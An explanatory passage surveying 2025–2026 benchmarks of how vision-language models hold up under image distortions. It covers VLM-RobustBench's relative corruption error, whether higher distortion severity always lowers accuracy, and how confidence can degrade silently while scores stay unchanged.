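Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, measured this directly. In March 2026 they tested 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. They used 49 distortions, 42 of them at three severities, for 133 settings in all. The questions came from MMBench, which mostly tests perception, and MMMU-Pro, which tests university-level subjects with ten options per question. Each model also answered the questions with the picture removed. The relative corruption error then compares the accuracy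 lost to a distortion with the accuracy that the picture had added:

$$\text{RCE}=\frac{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{distorted}}}{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{no picture}}}.$$

Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, scored 90.2% on MMBench with pictures and 42.0% without them. The most harmful distortion, a strong enlargement of the picture, lowered its score by 30.2 points, so its RCE was 63%. The table gives averages for the nine models that answered without reasoning first.

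| | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy added by the picture | 46.7 points | 11.9 points |
| RCE, low severity | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| RCE, middle severity | 4.0% | 6.3% |
| RCE, high severity | 9.7% | 13.0% |

MMMU-Pro is a poor test of vision for some of these models. Qwen3-VL-4B scored only 7.1 points higher with the images than without them, and distorting the images raised its score slightly on average.

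On MMBench, the most harmful distortions moved or resampled pixels. Strong enlargement lowered every model's score by 26 to 34 points, and strong elastic stretching lowered scores by about 25. Heavy JPEG compression lowered the Qwen and InternVL models' scores by less than one point. Saxena and colleagues conclude that the models are vulnerable to changes in spatial structure, perhaps because their image encoders cut pictures into patches.

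Some of their evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a distortion that leaves a class label correct can make the answer key wrong for other questions. Turning pictures upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points, and inverting the colours lowered them by 10.1. An upside-down chair is still a chair, but turning a picture upside down may change the answer to which object is on top, and inverting its colours may change the answer to what colour a car is.

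Reasoning before answering did not make the models more robust to image distortion. On clean MMMU-Pro questions, the version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason scored 50.0%, and the ordinary version scored 35.2%. Distortion lowered the reasoning version's score by 3.8 points on average and the ordinary version's by about half a point. The reasoning version's score may have dropped more because it made more use of the images.

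Saxena and colleagues also report an "mCE" of 62.9 for Qwen3-VL-30B on MMBench. They divide by Gemma 3's errors instead of AlexNet's, so this figure can't be compared with an mCE on ImageNet-C.

In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (October 2026), Lee, O'Neill and colleagues connected GLM-5.3, a language model without built-in vision, to an image encoder through a small trained network. The combined model scored 62.9% on MMMU-Pro with images and 41.9% without them. Moderate noise and changes in brightness or saturation caused no clear loss, but severe noise lowered the score by 21.4 points, about as much as the images had added.

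*BRUCE* (August 2026) tests models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 on distorted science questions. Claude scored 0% on one set of multiple-choice chemistry questions before any distortion, which the paper attributes to difficulty. Guessing would normally score above 0%, so a fault in how the test read Claude's answers is at least as likely.

### Whether greater severity always lowers accuracy

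ImageNet-C's severity levels are numbered on the assumption that each level is harder than the one before. Saxena and colleagues checked this assumption for every model and distortion, and recorded a violation whenever a stronger level reduced accuracy less than a weaker one. They found violations in 30.2% of cases on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro.

If severity had no effect, three levels would fall out of order five times in six (83%). Severity therefore matters on both sets of questions, and the average losses in the table above rise steadily with it. Any reversal counts as a violation, even one caused by a single question, and there were only 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro. A different sample of questions might reverse other pairs. Saxena and colleagues argue that the reversals cannot be sampling noise because the distortions and answers are fixed, but that only means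 the same questions would give the same result again.

Frosted-glass blur is a clearer exception. On MMBench, the InternVL models lost 9.8 points at low severity, 8.3 at middle and 7.1 at high, and the Qwen models showed the same pattern. The cause may be the program that applies the blur rather than the models. Such programs usually swap neighbouring pixels as well as blurring them, and the published settings vary only the width of the blur. A wider blur could smooth over the swapped pixels and make the picture easier to read.

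In *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (November 2026), accuracy on questions about overexposed pictures rose from 56.8% at severity 1 to 60.5% at severity 3. Accuracy also rose in the three other versions of the system that the study tested.

Saxena and colleagues also point out that mild frosted glass does more harm than many severe distortions of other types, which fits Becker and colleagues' finding that severity levels do not match across types. Severity describes how the distortion program was set, but a developer has to measure how much each setting harms a particular model.

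### Changes in confidence behind an unchanged score

Average accuracy can also hide new errors when other answers become correct. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) built a test called Bench-C from 849 multiple-choice questions, 19 corruptions and five severities, described in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*. In November 2025 they tested 13 models, all of which give a probability for each option. Across all conditions, 23% of answers that had been right on the clean picture became wrong, and 10% of wrong answers became right. Overall accuracy fell by 7.2 points, because a loss of 12.0 points was partly offset by a gain of 4.8. These rates are higher than a user would normally see, because the team kept only questions on which three small models had changed their answers under distortion.

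To track confidence, Sui and colleagues compute the distance between a model's confidence in its answer and the correctness of that answer:

$$\big|\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{answer is right}\}-\max_k p_k\,\big|,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of option $k$. If a model gives the right option 90% on the clean picture and 60% on the blurred one, its answer and its accuracy stay the same, but the distance rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The paper describes this as silent degradation. On average it was small, since confidence in answers that stayed right fell by only about two percentage points.

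Answers that turned from right to wrong are more worrying. For these answers, the distance rose by 0.679 on average, which is possible only if the model's confidence before and after the change averaged about 84%, so a system that passes low-confidence answers to a person would miss many of these mistakes.
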